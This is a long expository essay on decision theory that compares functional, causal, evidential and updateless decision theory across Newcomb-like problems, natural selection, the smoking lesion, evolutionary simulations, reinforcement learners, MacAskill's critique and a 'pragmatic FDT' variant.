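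Many people would find this trade unattractive because they want *this* life to go well, and would not give up much of it so that someone just like them could exist elsewhere. UDT is usually stated for agents who rank whole worlds or histories. "Let things go well for this instance" is not a ranking of that kind, since another instance in the same world would rank things differently. To apply UDT to such a person, a theorist has to decide how much that person cares about the other instances, which FDT doesn't specify either.

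Preferences don't account for the whole dispute, however. In omnizoid's case, the agent would rather live without legs than not exist, but omnizoid thinks she should keep them. Her preference could mean that she would give up her legs to avoid dying, as most people would. It could also mean that she would give them up to make it more likely that Prometheus, or someone like him, had created her. If she has only the first preference, she can keep her legs under FDT too, because nobody is threatening to kill her. If she also has the second, she should cut them off under FDT, but under CDT she should keep them because it is too late to affect whether she was created.

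## Can an agent influence natural selection in the same way?

In the second half of *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoreDB replaces Prometheus, the god who chooses people from a set of blueprints, with natural selection. All real people descend from an unbroken line of creatures that had offspring, and HonoreDB argues that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem should also try to have many children.

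The argument starts from everyday explanations, such as that a knife has a handle so that people can grip it safely, or that people have eyebrows to keep sweat out of their eyes. Both explain a thing by something that happens after it comes to exist. Most people would treat them as shorthand for a story about designers who foresaw a use, or ancestors who did better with eyebrows. HonoreDB thinks a one-boxer should take such explanations more literally, since she already says that box B is full because she is going to leave box A behind. By the same reasoning, she should say that she exists because she is going to have many children.

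This conclusion would be unwelcome. HonoreDB lists cheating, rape and murder among the acts that sometimes help a person have more children, and says that a one-boxer would have to weigh her objections to these acts against a lower chance of having existed. HonoreDB asks readers to refute the argument rather than act on it.

In the selection formula, s(*a*) is now the probability that the agent exists if her algorithm returns *a*. The argument works only if s is higher for "have many children" than for "have none".

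### What natural selection responds to

Some readers objected that nobody can bargain with a process that has no mind. HonoreDB had anticipated this with a case in which Omega reveals that a law of physics, not a thinking being, determines whether the money goes into box B. A one-boxer would have no reason to change her choice. HonoreDB later added a predictor produced by evolution and trained on copies of every human mind that has ever existed. It could predict well without knowing that it was predicting anything. These are good replies, because an FDT agent needs the contents of the box to depend on her output, whether or not anyone intended that.

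A better objection is that the process that produced the agent did not depend on her output. One commenter points out that evolution contains no model of her and no computation like hers, so learning what she will decide gives her no further information about what evolution did. Prometheus examined a blueprint to predict what the grown person would choose, whereas natural selection works through the offspring that creatures actually have. Another commenter notes that people who make no effort to maximise their offspring are "still getting away with existing." If the agent has no children, her genes become rarer in later generations, but her parents have still had her.

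Having many children does make it more likely that people like the agent will exist in the future. This is an ordinary causal effect, so a CDT agent who wants such people to exist can have children for that reason. For people who already exist, natural selection implies only that they tend to have inherited inclinations that led their ancestors to have children.

Those inclinations may not even lead to more children now. One reader suggests that genes influence sex drive and the pursuit of status more than decisions about family size, so someone with contraceptives can follow every instinct that selection favoured and remain childless. Another asks whether the agent should do what gave her ancestors many children or what would give her many children today. HonoreDB answers that it might be both.

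### The smoking lesion

A commenter on HonoreDB's post argues that the case has the structure of the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) works through a version with a gene in place of the lesion. 75% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the gene. Of those with the gene, 80% get cancer, compared with 20% of everyone else. Smoking is worth 5 to the agent and cancer −100.

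An EDT agent takes her own act as evidence about her genes.

| | Chance of the gene | Chance of cancer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 75% | 65% | −60 |
| Abstain | 10% | 26% | −26 |

An EDT agent abstains. A CDT agent gives the gene the same probability *g* whatever she does, so her chance of cancer is 0.2 + 0.6*g* either way. Smoking is worth −15 − 60*g* and abstaining is worth −20 − 60*g*, so she smokes. An FDT agent does the same calculation and also smokes, because whether she smokes is the only thing in the problem that depends on her algorithm's output. Yudkowsky and Soares count this among the problems where FDT agents do better than EDT agents.

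In the commenter's comparison, smoking corresponds to acting well in defiance of one's reproductive drives, the lesion to genes that incline a person to do so, and cancer to a lower chance of having been born. Theories such as FDT, which recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem, therefore give an agent no reason to have children for evolution's sake.

Someone replied that the lesion is linked only to an urge, and that an agent who has noticed the urge can decide freely what to do about it, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to her final decision. Reproduction seemed to them more like Newcomb's problem, because genes pass to the next generation only if people reproduce. But this conflates passing on genes with inheriting them, and the agent's decision affects only whether she passes them on.

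HonoreDB's argument is even weaker than the comparison with the lesion suggests, because the smoker does not yet know whether she will get cancer, while the person thinking about children already knows that she exists. Having children can't be good news about something she is already sure of, so even an EDT agent who would abstain from smoking has no reason to have children in order to exist. The correlation would give her a reason only if she treated her policy as evidence about her ancestors and also refused to update on her own existence. An updateless EDT agent would do both, but updateless EDT is only one of the theories that recommend taking one box.

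It is also doubtful that the correlation holds for her. Demski points out that the smoking statistics would not fit a population of CDT agents. The same applies here, because any statistics connecting genes with family size come from people who mostly did not consult a decision theory. One of HonoreDB's readers thought that following a decision theory against one's instincts should break the connection between genes and choice, unless the genes had made one adopt the theory. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses models of deliberation to defend a similar idea, the tickle defence, though he calls the proposal modest.

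### Parents who must have had children

Another commenter tried to settle the matter by calculation. If a predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 95% of the time, one-boxing yields $950,000 on average and two-boxing yields $51,000 (the comment gives $50,950 because it leaves out the $1,000 in box A when the predictor errs). The averages are the same if the predictor never studies the player and instead looks at the person most like her. That person makes the same choice as she does 95% of the time, and the predictor fills box B if that person took one box.

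In the final case, evolution is the predictor and the people most like her are her parents. "One-boxing" now means having children, and a child again has a 95% chance of choosing as her parents did. But she exists, so her parents must have had children. The probability that they "one-boxed" is therefore 1, and box B is full whatever she does. In this model, 95% of people take one box, and the other 5% take both and get an extra $1,000.

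The reply was that the same reasoning would lead her to take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where she can also see what the predictor expected. CDT and EDT agents accept that conclusion, but an updateless agent doesn't, so the calculation gives her no reason to ignore evolution.

Another commenter's example gives her one. A predictor, whom the commenter calls God, offers everyone in the world a pair of transparent boxes, once each. He predicts that everyone will leave box A, so he puts $1,000,000 in box B every time. He is nearly always right, because box A contains a white elephant that most people would pay to avoid. The agent values the white elephant at $1,000. Should she take box A?

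She should take both boxes, even under UDT, because the predictor would have filled box B whatever her algorithm returned. His record is excellent, but s is the same for both outputs, so the selection term in the formula is zero. It doesn't matter that she can see the box is full. Most people want children, just as most people in the example don't want the elephant. A guess that any given person will have children would be fairly accurate, but it would not depend on that person's decision.

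The predictor who consults the most similar person is harder to classify. HonoreDB thinks a one-boxer should treat him like any other predictor, as long as the difference in payoffs is large enough to make up for an imperfect match. For an FDT agent, whether to do so depends on why she and the other person agree. Her output bears on what the other person did if both work through the same problem in the same way, but not if they just share a taste for risk inherited from a common grandmother, even if they agree 95% of the time.

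### The same gene in every ancestor

The best argument for HonoreDB's position comes from a commenter who asks the agent to think about genes instead of people. Suppose a gene G affects how its carriers decide whether to reproduce. If G leads them not to, the agent's ancestors who carried it would have had no children, and she would not exist. If G produces the agent's algorithm, the same algorithm ran in those ancestors, so by deciding against having children she would also be making that decision for her ancestors.

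Someone answered that this is false, since the ancestors who carried G did reproduce and the agent does exist. This is the argument from certainty again, and it won't persuade an updateless agent. To judge the gene argument on the agent's terms, we need to ask how similar the ancestors' decisions would have to be to hers.

With the values used for Schwarz's Procreation case, the agent should have children only if there is more than a 60% chance that she would not exist had her algorithm returned "no children". If only one ancestor's decision matters, the chance that this ancestor ran her algorithm on the same input must be above 60%. But a refusal by any ancestor in the line would have prevented her birth, so a longer line lowers the chance required for each ancestor. If these chances are independent, about 9% each is enough with ten ancestors, and about 0.9% each with a hundred. A longer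 line helps the argument less if the chances are not independent.

Even 0.9% is too high for most ancestors. An ancestor did not run the algorithm if she never deliberated about having offspring, or if she had children because she had sex without contraceptives. Those who did deliberate had different information and had never heard of a bargain with evolution. One commenter compares the agent to someone who thinks of a product she would love to buy but finds that nobody sells it, because she is the first to have had the idea.

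HonoreDB replies by describing the decision more abstractly. The ancestors could also have talked themselves out of having children, and ideas hostile to reproduction have existed throughout history. But a more abstract description covers more ancestors only by leaving out what makes the agent's decision hers. Perhaps she and a medieval ancestor both weighed what they wanted and did what seemed best. That function can return "children" for the ancestor's wants and circumstances and "no children" for the agent's, and a different output in one case need not mean a different output in the other. Similarly, G may have influenced both decisions, but it was at most one factor in each. Supposing that the agent's whole deliberation came out differently does not mean supposing that G had a different effect on someone else.

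Another reader thought the agent could have some influence on evolution, but that the more she knows about why her ancestors had children, the less influence she has. Similarly, a voter can treat her own resolution as bearing on how other people vote only to the extent that it changes what she expects of them, given everything else she knows. She usually knows a lot about them already, just as the agent knows a lot about her ancestors' reasons for having children. On this view, the agent could have some influence if she based her decision on considerations simple enough to have occurred to her ancestors, but such cases would be rare because human minds are complicated.

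The commenter with the product also describes a world where HonoreDB would be right. Conditions on a planet have stayed almost exactly the same for an unimaginable number of generations. Every few generations the environment resets and only spores survive, so nobody can leave a message or build on earlier discoveries. An inhabitant who thinks of the argument can be fairly sure that her ancestors thought of it too, in the same circumstances. This is the case from *On Functional Decision Theory* with a long line of ancestors instead of one father. An inhabitant who would rather live happily than make her existence more likely can still refuse to have children. Natural selection also has little to do with this case, because her decision bears on what her ancestors decided, and people who decide against children have no descendants whether or not anything has evolved.

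The argument might become true if many generations had children because they believed it, since their descendants would then have ancestors who reasoned this way. One reader pointed out that the first generations would have to believe it by mistake, because none of their ancestors had reasoned this way. Another thought this was a reason not to spread the argument.

### What selection builds

Natural selection affects which kinds of agent there are, although it does not respond to what an agent is going to decide. If agents who take one box earn more, and agents who earn more leave more copies, one-boxers should spread even if nothing predicts their choices. Topper tested this in a simulation.

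The agents play a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. The 10,000 agents are divided equally among unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors (who stand for CDT agents) and FDT agents. Before each game, each player receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent who gets the signal "FDT" reasons that her opponent is probably running her own algorithm on the same input, and cooperates. She defects on any other signal. After 100 rounds, the simulation copies 1% of the agents, favouring high earners, removes 1%, favouring low earners, and changes 0.1% to a random type.

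In the first generation, FDT agents had an expected payoff of 6.8 per round, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they later took over the population. They also took over in six runs with random payoffs and, more slowly, in a run that began with about nine CDT agents for every FDT agent. Without mutation, the ratio in that last case stayed near nine to one because FDT agents met each other too rarely to gain from cooperating. FDT agents win when signals are about 65% accurate, but at 60% or below, cooperating is never worthwhile for them, so they behave exactly like defectors and spread no faster.

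Topper also ran the transparent Newcomb problem with 3,000 agents, a 99% accurate predictor, and prizes of 10,000 and 1,000. By the formulas in the paper, a one-boxer averages 9,910 a round and a two-boxer 1,100. FDT agents spread so quickly that after 200 generations it made no difference if the population had started with only CDT agents. When Topper drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly took over in only three of six runs. One should expect this, because one-boxing earns more on average only when the predictor's accuracy exceeds *H*/(2*H* − *L*), where *H* is the large prize and *L* the small one. This threshold is close to 1 when the prizes are nearly equal. Below it, FDT agents take both boxes too.

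Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, had reached a similar result mathematically. They match predictors at random with people whose type the predictors can observe. People who account for their own predictability when calculating expected utility take one box, while those who ignore it take both. Evolution favours the one-boxers, and they give a causal analysis to show that this requires no unusual assumptions about causation.

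Topper hopes that such simulations will dissolve the dispute about what it means to be rational, but a causal theorist can accept all of these results, because she already grants that a disposition to take one box can be worth having. The simulation also doesn't test FDT's reasoning, since its FDT agents would spread just as fast if they only followed the rule "cooperate with anyone who looks like me". No agent in it can send the FDT signal and then defect, though such a mimic would do well for as long as the signal deceived others. Topper leaves out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity, so the results can't show that FDT does better than EDT, under which agents would also cooperate with their twins.

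The Newcomb runs, however, meet the condition that human ancestry does not. Apart from occasional mutants, every FDT agent in them is a copy of earlier FDT agents, and each generation faces the same problem. If her algorithm returned "both boxes", her predecessors would have earned less and she would be less likely to exist. This doesn't change what she should do, because one-boxing already earns her the most money. If the simulation instead copied agents for doing something they disliked, an FDT agent who valued having existed would face HonoreDB's dilemma.

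### What a learner settles on

Trial-and-error learning also shapes decision-makers without forecasting what they will do, but it can produce the opposite result. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study *value-based* reinforcement learners, programs that keep a running estimate of the reward that follows each action in each state. They mostly take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally try the others.

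Bell and colleagues put these learners in environments that respond to the learner's policy as well as its actions. Their main example is a self-driving car. If the car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers didn't know which it had chosen, it might well learn that careful driving is better. Once many such cars are on the road and people know that they rarely take risks, drivers start to cut them off. The car's policy then affects which situations it faces, just as a victim's policy affects whether she gets a blackmailer's letter.

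Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the action with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy in the states it keeps visiting. A policy is ratifiable if the learner could not do better by departing from it on a single occasion.

Their version of Newcomb's problem shows what this rules out. Let *x* be the probability with which the learner takes one box. The predictor knows *x* and fills the opaque box with that probability. The full box is worth 10 and the other box 5, so the expected rewards are

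one box: 10*x*

both boxes: 10*x* + 5

whole policy: *x* · 10*x* + (1 − *x*)(10*x* + 5) = 5 + 5*x*

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of *x*, the learner finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so it shifts towards taking both. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5.

This depends on the learner continuing to experiment and on the predictor responding to the learner's probabilities rather than to the action it is about to take. A learner that stops experimenting may never discover that taking both boxes pays more, and it could settle on one-boxing. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. A learner in that position would find the opaque box full nearly every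 time it took one box and empty nearly every time it took both, so it would learn to take one.

*Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes learning of this last kind. An agent who faces a series of similar Newcomb-like problems, and repeats whichever choices were followed by high rewards, ends up choosing as EDT recommends without having to ask whether her choices caused the rewards.

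The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle at all. In Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two cities, and Death, who can predict the man's policy, waits in the city where he expects the man to go. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes whichever action currently looks best can't do that, so it keeps switching between the cities. Bell and colleagues prove that in another problem, even learners that randomise more smoothly almost never settle. Other problems have several ratifiable policies, some worse than others. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the learner's policy, though, some learners do find the best policy, which is to play each move equally often.

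Bell and colleagues suggest that a program could in principle avoid the trouble by learning the value of whole policies instead of single actions, although it is not yet clear how practical this would be. Selection in Topper's simulation already acts on whole policies, because a copy inherits the entire decision rule. It compares agents who always take one box with agents who always take both, while a value-based learner compares the two actions under its current policy.

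## Is there a sharp line between a chooser and an indifferent process?

Aims cannot be all that separates a blackmailer from natural selection. A blackmailer cares what her victim will do and natural selection has no aims, which seems to explain why refusing can keep letters away while having children cannot make one's own birth more likely. But an FDT agent also takes one box when a law of physics, with no mind behind it, fills box B according to what the agent will do.

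### Dependence, accuracy and aims

A selector's dependence, accuracy and aims often occur together and are easy to confuse. *Dependence* means that the selection would differ if the agent's algorithm returned a different output and everything unaffected by that output stayed the same. In the selection formula, this means that s(*a*) and s(*b*) differ for at least one pair of outputs *a* and *b*. *Accuracy* is how often the selection fits what the agent actually does. *Aims* lead a selector to behave differently when it stands to gain from doing so.

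A selector can be accurate even if its prediction doesn't depend on how the agent decides. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Suppose 90% of each group follow the tendency, and the predictor puts $1 million in box B for every Scot and for nobody else. The predictor is then right 90% of the time. If the two groups are the same size, one-boxers leave with $900,000 on average and two-boxers with $101,000. But the contents of box B depend only on the agent's nationality, so every agent gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, and an FDT agent does so.

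An EDT agent who knows her own nationality does the same. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that no English one-boxer ever finds a million dollars, so taking one box would not be good news for an English agent.

The table applies the three features to selectors that might fill box B, and to a blackmailer deciding whether to send a letter.

| Selector | Dependence on the agent's output | Accuracy | Aims | What an FDT agent does |
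|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin | None | 50% | None | Takes both boxes |
| A gene linked to one-boxing | None | As good as the correlation | None | Takes both boxes |
| A predictor who goes by nationality | None, unless many compatriots share her reasoning | 90% in the example | Perhaps to be right | Takes both boxes |
| A predictor who looks up the most similar past player | Only if that player reasoned as she does | However often the two agree | Perhaps to be right | Takes one box if the dependence is strong enough |
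| A physical law that runs her algorithm | Complete | Perfect | None | Takes one box |
| Omega | Nearly complete | Nearly perfect | None stated | Takes one box |
| A blackmailer who predicts her victims | As strong as her forecasts | Varies | Money | Refuses if the forecasts are good enough |

The FDT agent chooses according to the dependence column. Accuracy matters to her only to the extent that it comes from dependence, because only then can she use it to get a better result.

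### Does it matter whether the selector cares?

We can test whether aims matter in themselves by changing only the aims. Omega might fill the box because it likes one-boxers, because it dislikes two-boxers, or because an old program makes it do so. If s(*a*) and the payoffs stay the same, each output has the same expected utility and FDT gives the same advice. Dai's test in *Towards a New Decision Theory* doesn't mention aims either. Under that test, an agent with input X may ignore any part of the world that never calls her algorithm with X and is logically independent of its output.

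A selector can also have aims even if its selection doesn't depend on what the agent would do. For example, a blackmailer who wants money but cannot tell payers from refusers has to treat them alike. Refusing then doesn't prevent any blackmail letters, so an FDT agent who receives one pays if the demand is less than the threatened damage.

Still, a selector with aims often has a reason to find out what the agent will do. If half of all companies would pay, the ransomware gang that demands $100 and loses $25 on each refusal makes an average of $37.50 per company by attacking everyone. With 99% accurate forecasts it makes about $49.38, so the forecasts are worth almost $12 per company. If a refusal costs it only 50 cents, it makes $49.75 by attacking everyone, and the forecasts are worth nothing. The gang's aims are the same in both cases, but only the larger loss gives it a reason to make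 its attacks depend on what a company would do.

Whether a process has aims also affects how it responds when agents change their behaviour. If every Scot learned FDT and began to take both boxes, a predictor who wanted to be right would notice and stop filling boxes for Scots, whereas a physical law that filled them would continue to do so. An agent facing the law can therefore work out the best policy without worrying that the law will change in response, but an agent facing the predictor also has to consider how the predictor will respond as more people adopt that policy.

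This difference disappears within a single fixed problem. One can describe any predictor as a player who values only following her own rule, without changing how the predictor behaves. A selector's aims therefore help an agent forecast what the selector will do in new circumstances, but they give the agent no influence beyond what she already has through the selector's dependence on her.

### Predictors who know little about the agent

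MacAskill instead concludes from the Scots and the English that FDT agents would take both boxes in the vast majority of possible Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory. A predictor might also go by how the agent has behaved before, or paint the transparent box green because she knows the agent finds that colour hard to resist. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog adds a predictor who only checks whether the agent had a professor who took both boxes. None of these predictors runs anything like the agent's algorithm, but the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

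Demski accepts part of this. He separates *evidential* Newcomb problems, in which the forecast is correlated with the agent's act, from *functional* ones, in which it depends on her algorithm's output. He thinks taking both boxes is reasonable in some problems that are evidential but not functional. He also shares the intuition that FDT agents take both boxes more often than they should, but he treats this as a requirement that a future theory of impossible suppositions must meet.

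He adds that nationality might not be completely independent of the agent's output. Suppose the agent is a Scot who takes both boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If her algorithm returned "one box", the others who read it might take one box too. Suppose also that the predictor goes by what most Scots do. If 45% of them now take one box, the figure would rise to 55% and the predictor would fill the box. If only 30% do, it would rise to 40% and the box would stay empty. So the agent might have some influence over a predictor who has never heard of her, though usually not enough to matter.

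MacAskill's predictor who goes by past behaviour is a harder case. If the agent made her earlier choices by the same reasoning she is using now, then her algorithm has already run on similar inputs, and the predictor has seen the results. If the algorithm returned something different now, it could well have returned something different in those earlier choices too. That depends on how far the impossible supposition extends to similar problems, which Schwarz complained nobody had explained. Painting the box green is a simpler case, because the paint works through the agent's weakness for the colour, which she would have even if her algorithm returned something else.

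### Two arguments from continuity

MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction, so a theory that treats them very differently will give arbitrary advice. In his first argument, a physical process S, like the smoking lesion, tends to make people take one box and also tends to put money in the opaque box. An FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose S affects the money only through a person, who looks at S, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders will now recommend one box, and he asks why it should matter that S works through a person. The person might understand only part of what she is doing, or hardly any of it.

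One commenter, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, denied that FDT's advice changes, because the FDT agent takes one box only if S depends on her decision, and having somebody read S does not create that dependence. This seems right if the person only checks whether S is present, as one might check for a gene. But S might be the detailed structure of the agent's brain, and the person might work out from it what the agent would do. The person would then have to go through something like the agent's reasoning, and the result would depend on the agent's output. The same would be true if a machine did the calculation.

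In Bentham's Bulldog's version, the two predictors do not differ even in accuracy. One checks a gene, and the other runs a simulation that is wrong in exactly the same cases. He says an FDT agent takes both boxes against the first predictor but not the second. A commenter answered that if the simulation always agrees with the gene, its result does not depend on what FDT recommends, so an FDT agent takes both boxes either way. This follows if the simulation would still agree with the gene even if the agent's output were different. But if the simulation runs the agent's algorithm and has only happened to agree with the gene so far, a different output would break the agreement, and the agent should take one box. We cannot tell from the two predictors' records which of these is true.

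In his second argument, MacAskill imagines a series of Newcomb problems in which S gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent making predictions. At some point, FDT's advice must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change in S could make that difference.

Several commenters replied that small changes often tip a decision. If the price of one hotel rises a penny at a time, a traveller will eventually switch to another. A similar calculation covers S. Suppose the agent thinks the contents of box B depend perfectly on her output with probability *d*, and otherwise not at all. Taking one box then gains her *d* × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so it is better if *d* is above 0.001. Her choice switches abruptly at that point, but the two options are worth the same there, so a tiny mistake about *d* costs her almost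 nothing.

Demski points out that CDT agents face similar jumps. A coin might determine which of two causal structures an agent is in, and a small change in the coin's bias could change what she should do.

These replies work if *d* rises gradually. But MacAskill can stipulate that the agent knows exactly how S works at each step. If S either runs her algorithm or doesn't, *d* jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere in the series, and the value of taking one box rises by $1,000,000 at the same step. To avoid this, a defender of FDT needs dependence to come in degrees even for someone who knows all the physical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares think it does, as with the occasionally faulty calculator, but a calculator's error rate is easy to measure. Nobody has explained how to measure the degree to which a half-finished predictor runs someone's algorithm.

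### The calculator with the minus signs

MacAskill thinks there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If a minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then gives the negative of the answer, so the two run different algorithms. If the foreigners use a minus sign to mark *positive* numbers, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks the calculators are just two physical processes, and what they compute depends on how somebody chooses to interpret them. Whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm would then also depend on interpretation.

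Bentham's Bulldog has an objection that applies even when the notation is clear. A predictor's algorithm is almost never identical to the agent's. Suppose the agent's function returned something it cannot return. He sees no fact that could settle whether a slightly different function would also return something else, so he thinks FDT gives no advice unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

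The calculators are the easier problem, because someone who has worked out a long sum on one knows what the other will show, whatever the minus signs mean. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay makes the same kind of inference about the twins in a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines that he is a program in a red room and his twin is one in a blue room. The twin's programming language is the same as his, except that capital and small letters have swapped meanings. If he supposes that he cooperates, he can swap "red" and "blue" throughout his reasoning and it remains valid, so he would also cooperate in the blue room. Translating a program into the other language never changes what it does, so he can conclude that his twin cooperates too without deciding whether the two programs are "really" the same.

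MacAskill's more serious worry is that there are too many such translations. Given enough freedom to say which physical states count as which steps, one can interpret almost any complicated process as running almost any algorithm. If part of the American economy matched FDT's algorithm under one of these translations, supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must rule this out and that nobody has one. He adds that he already needs there to be facts about which computations are running, because he thinks that whether an animal is suffering depends on them.

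However, to make a contrived reading that matches the economy with her algorithm, the agent would probably have to know what the economy had done and then choose labels to fit. With such a reading, she learns nothing new about the economy by supposing a different output. By contrast, the rule about minus signs can be stated in advance and still works for sums that nobody has done yet.

### Pragmatic FDT

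*Pragmatic FDT*, a version of the theory that appeared in July 2026 in reply to these criticisms, makes usefulness part of the definition. Its proponent no longer tries to say when two algorithms are the same. Instead, an agent looks for relabellings she can find and test.

Let *f* be the agent's policy, *g* some process elsewhere in the world, and φ a reversible way of relabelling inputs and outputs. The two match under φ if, for every input *x* that matters,

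φ(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(φ(*x*))

For the calculators, φ keeps the sum the same and flips the sign of the answer. The two processes need not match in everything they do. To cooperate with a twin, an agent needs to know only that they will both cooperate or both defect.

A pragmatic FDT agent makes her decision in four steps.

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much utility she expects from it.
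2. She searches for relabellings under which her own decision process probably matches something in the world.
3. For each relabelling, she finds the policy that would be best if choosing it also set the matching process. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world ignores her.
4. She adopts the best of these policies if it beats the CDT option, and follows CDT if none does.

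In Newcomb's problem, suppose she expects the box to be empty unless the match is real. CDT's option, taking both boxes, is then worth $1,000. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 times the probability of a match, so she takes one box if that probability is above 0.001. The comparison is flawed because CDT's estimate in the first step ignores any match. An agent who was more than 99.9% sure that the box was already full would therefore expect over $1,000,000 from taking both. She would take both even if she were certain of the match, from which she should have inferred that taking both would leave the box empty.

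She finds matches by ordinary methods. Exact copies are easy to recognise. Two different sorting programs match if they always put a list in the same order. When she can't see inside a process, she can try many inputs and look for one where its output differs from hers. If someone claims to predict people, she can use randomised trials to test whether the predictor is tracking people's decisions or just something correlated with them, such as a gene. Nobody has suggested a match between a person's brain and the economy that the person could use, so she ignores that possibility.

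This answers the calculator case well and the economy case reasonably well, but it is less successful with impossible suppositions. In the third step, the agent still has to suppose that she chooses policies she won't choose, and that the matching process changes with them. The proponent's remedy is to stop her from following such a supposition far enough to reach a contradiction. That may work in practice, but it doesn't explain why the suppositions she does follow are the right ones.

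Pragmatic FDT also accepts MacAskill's jumps and adds another. Its proponent considers a series of increasingly capable predictors.

| Predictor and agent | What the agent does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor goes by nationality | Takes both boxes | Her policy does not change her nationality |
| The predictor is a shrewd person relying on instinct | Usually takes both boxes | Instinct reads her too poorly |
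| Omega simulates her | Takes one box | The simulation's choice matches hers |
| Omega simulates her, and she can tell when she is simulated | Takes one box in the simulation and both in reality | The two situations are different inputs |

The advice switches from two boxes to one and then back to two. On this account, neither switch is arbitrary, because a useful match appears or changes at each one. The agent takes both boxes at the bottom of the series because she can't influence the forecast, and at the top because she can control it without giving anything up.

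The shrewd person is the doubtful case. Suppose his guess depends on her output 40% of the time and is otherwise no better than a coin toss, so he is right 70% of the time. Taking one box then has an expected value of $700,000, and taking both has an expected value of $301,000. By the theory's third step, she should take one box. She should take both only if his instinct responds to something she can change separately from her output, such as how sincere she looks. A person who can't fake sincerity may have to become sincere. The proponent allows for this in Parfit's hitchhiker, who might make herself willing to pay by concentrating on her gratitude to the driver.

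The proponent also has the agent fall back on CDT when others try to use predictions to extort her. That protects her from being persuaded to pay by clever arguments about what a predictor must have foreseen. But a CDT agent pays when an ordinary blackmailer threatens her, so to refuse, she has to keep relying on the match between her policy and the blackmailer's forecast.

On this view, much of what MacAskill said about the range of cases in which FDT agents take one box is right. An agent who can't find a usable match takes both boxes, even if a match exists, and two agents with different abilities may rightly choose differently in the same problem. This matters little when the prediction is based on nationality, because taking one box then looks foolish once the agent knows how the predictor works. It matters more when the prediction is based on past behaviour or someone's face, since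 real people mostly judge one another in these ways and the agent has to estimate how much her output affects the result.

### A prediction that is right by luck

The accurate forecasts so far have come from dependence or correlation, but one could also come from chance. In *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, Omega draws a program at random from an enormous but finite set. Omega tells the program that it is playing against itself, and puts $1,000,000 in a box if the program answers "take 1 box". The player, also a program from that set, then learns which program Omega drew and takes either that box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. By coincidence, Omega has drawn an exact copy of the player. What should the player do?

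A player has good reason to take one box. The copy had the same input and gave the same answer, so a player who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and a player who takes both gets $1,000. A CDT program that is unsure whether it is the player or the copy also concludes that it should take one box. Every program that Omega draws sees a match, while players almost never do, so a program that sees a match is almost certainly the drawn one, and it fills the box by answering "take 1 box".

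Yet a programmer who has to submit a player should submit one that always takes both boxes, because her choice has no effect on the draw. The alternative is a program that takes one box only when it sees a match. If Omega draws that program, submitting it earns $1,000,000, while submitting the one that always takes both boxes earns $1,001,000. If Omega draws anything else, the two submissions earn the same amount.

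A commenter explains this with a set of only two programs, which give opposite answers when they see a match and otherwise take both boxes. If the player takes one box on a match, it gets $1,000,000 when Omega draws its copy and $1,000 when Omega draws its opposite, or $500,500 on average. If it takes both on a match, it gets $1,000 against its copy and $1,001,000 against its opposite, or $501,000 on average. The opposite program is like the foreign calculator, since it runs the same reasoning and reverses the answer. A different output from the player's algorithm would therefore empty the box under one draw and fill it under the other. Before the draw, the player's output has no overall influence on what Omega puts in the box, which is full half the time either way.

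*Lucky Omega Problem* replaces the boxes with a prisoner's dilemma and compares four approaches. CDT with uncertainty about which program one is, FDT, and a "logical" approach that counts every program with the same decision procedure all recommend cooperating. UDT, understood as doing what the best program in the agent's place would do, recommends defecting. One possible lesson is that a prediction can matter even if it is right by accident. Another is that it matters only if the prediction and the agent's behaviour share a common cause. That condition seems too strict for FDT, because it would also rule out cooperation between Yudkowsky and Soares's two species, which arrived at the same decision theory independently.

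Another commenter traces the conflict to updating, because Omega is not a predictor before the draw but is a perfect one once the player takes the match as given. The commenter prefers to update here, but thinks that no hidden fact makes either answer correct. Someone else thinks UDT's answer is right and sees nothing strange in it.

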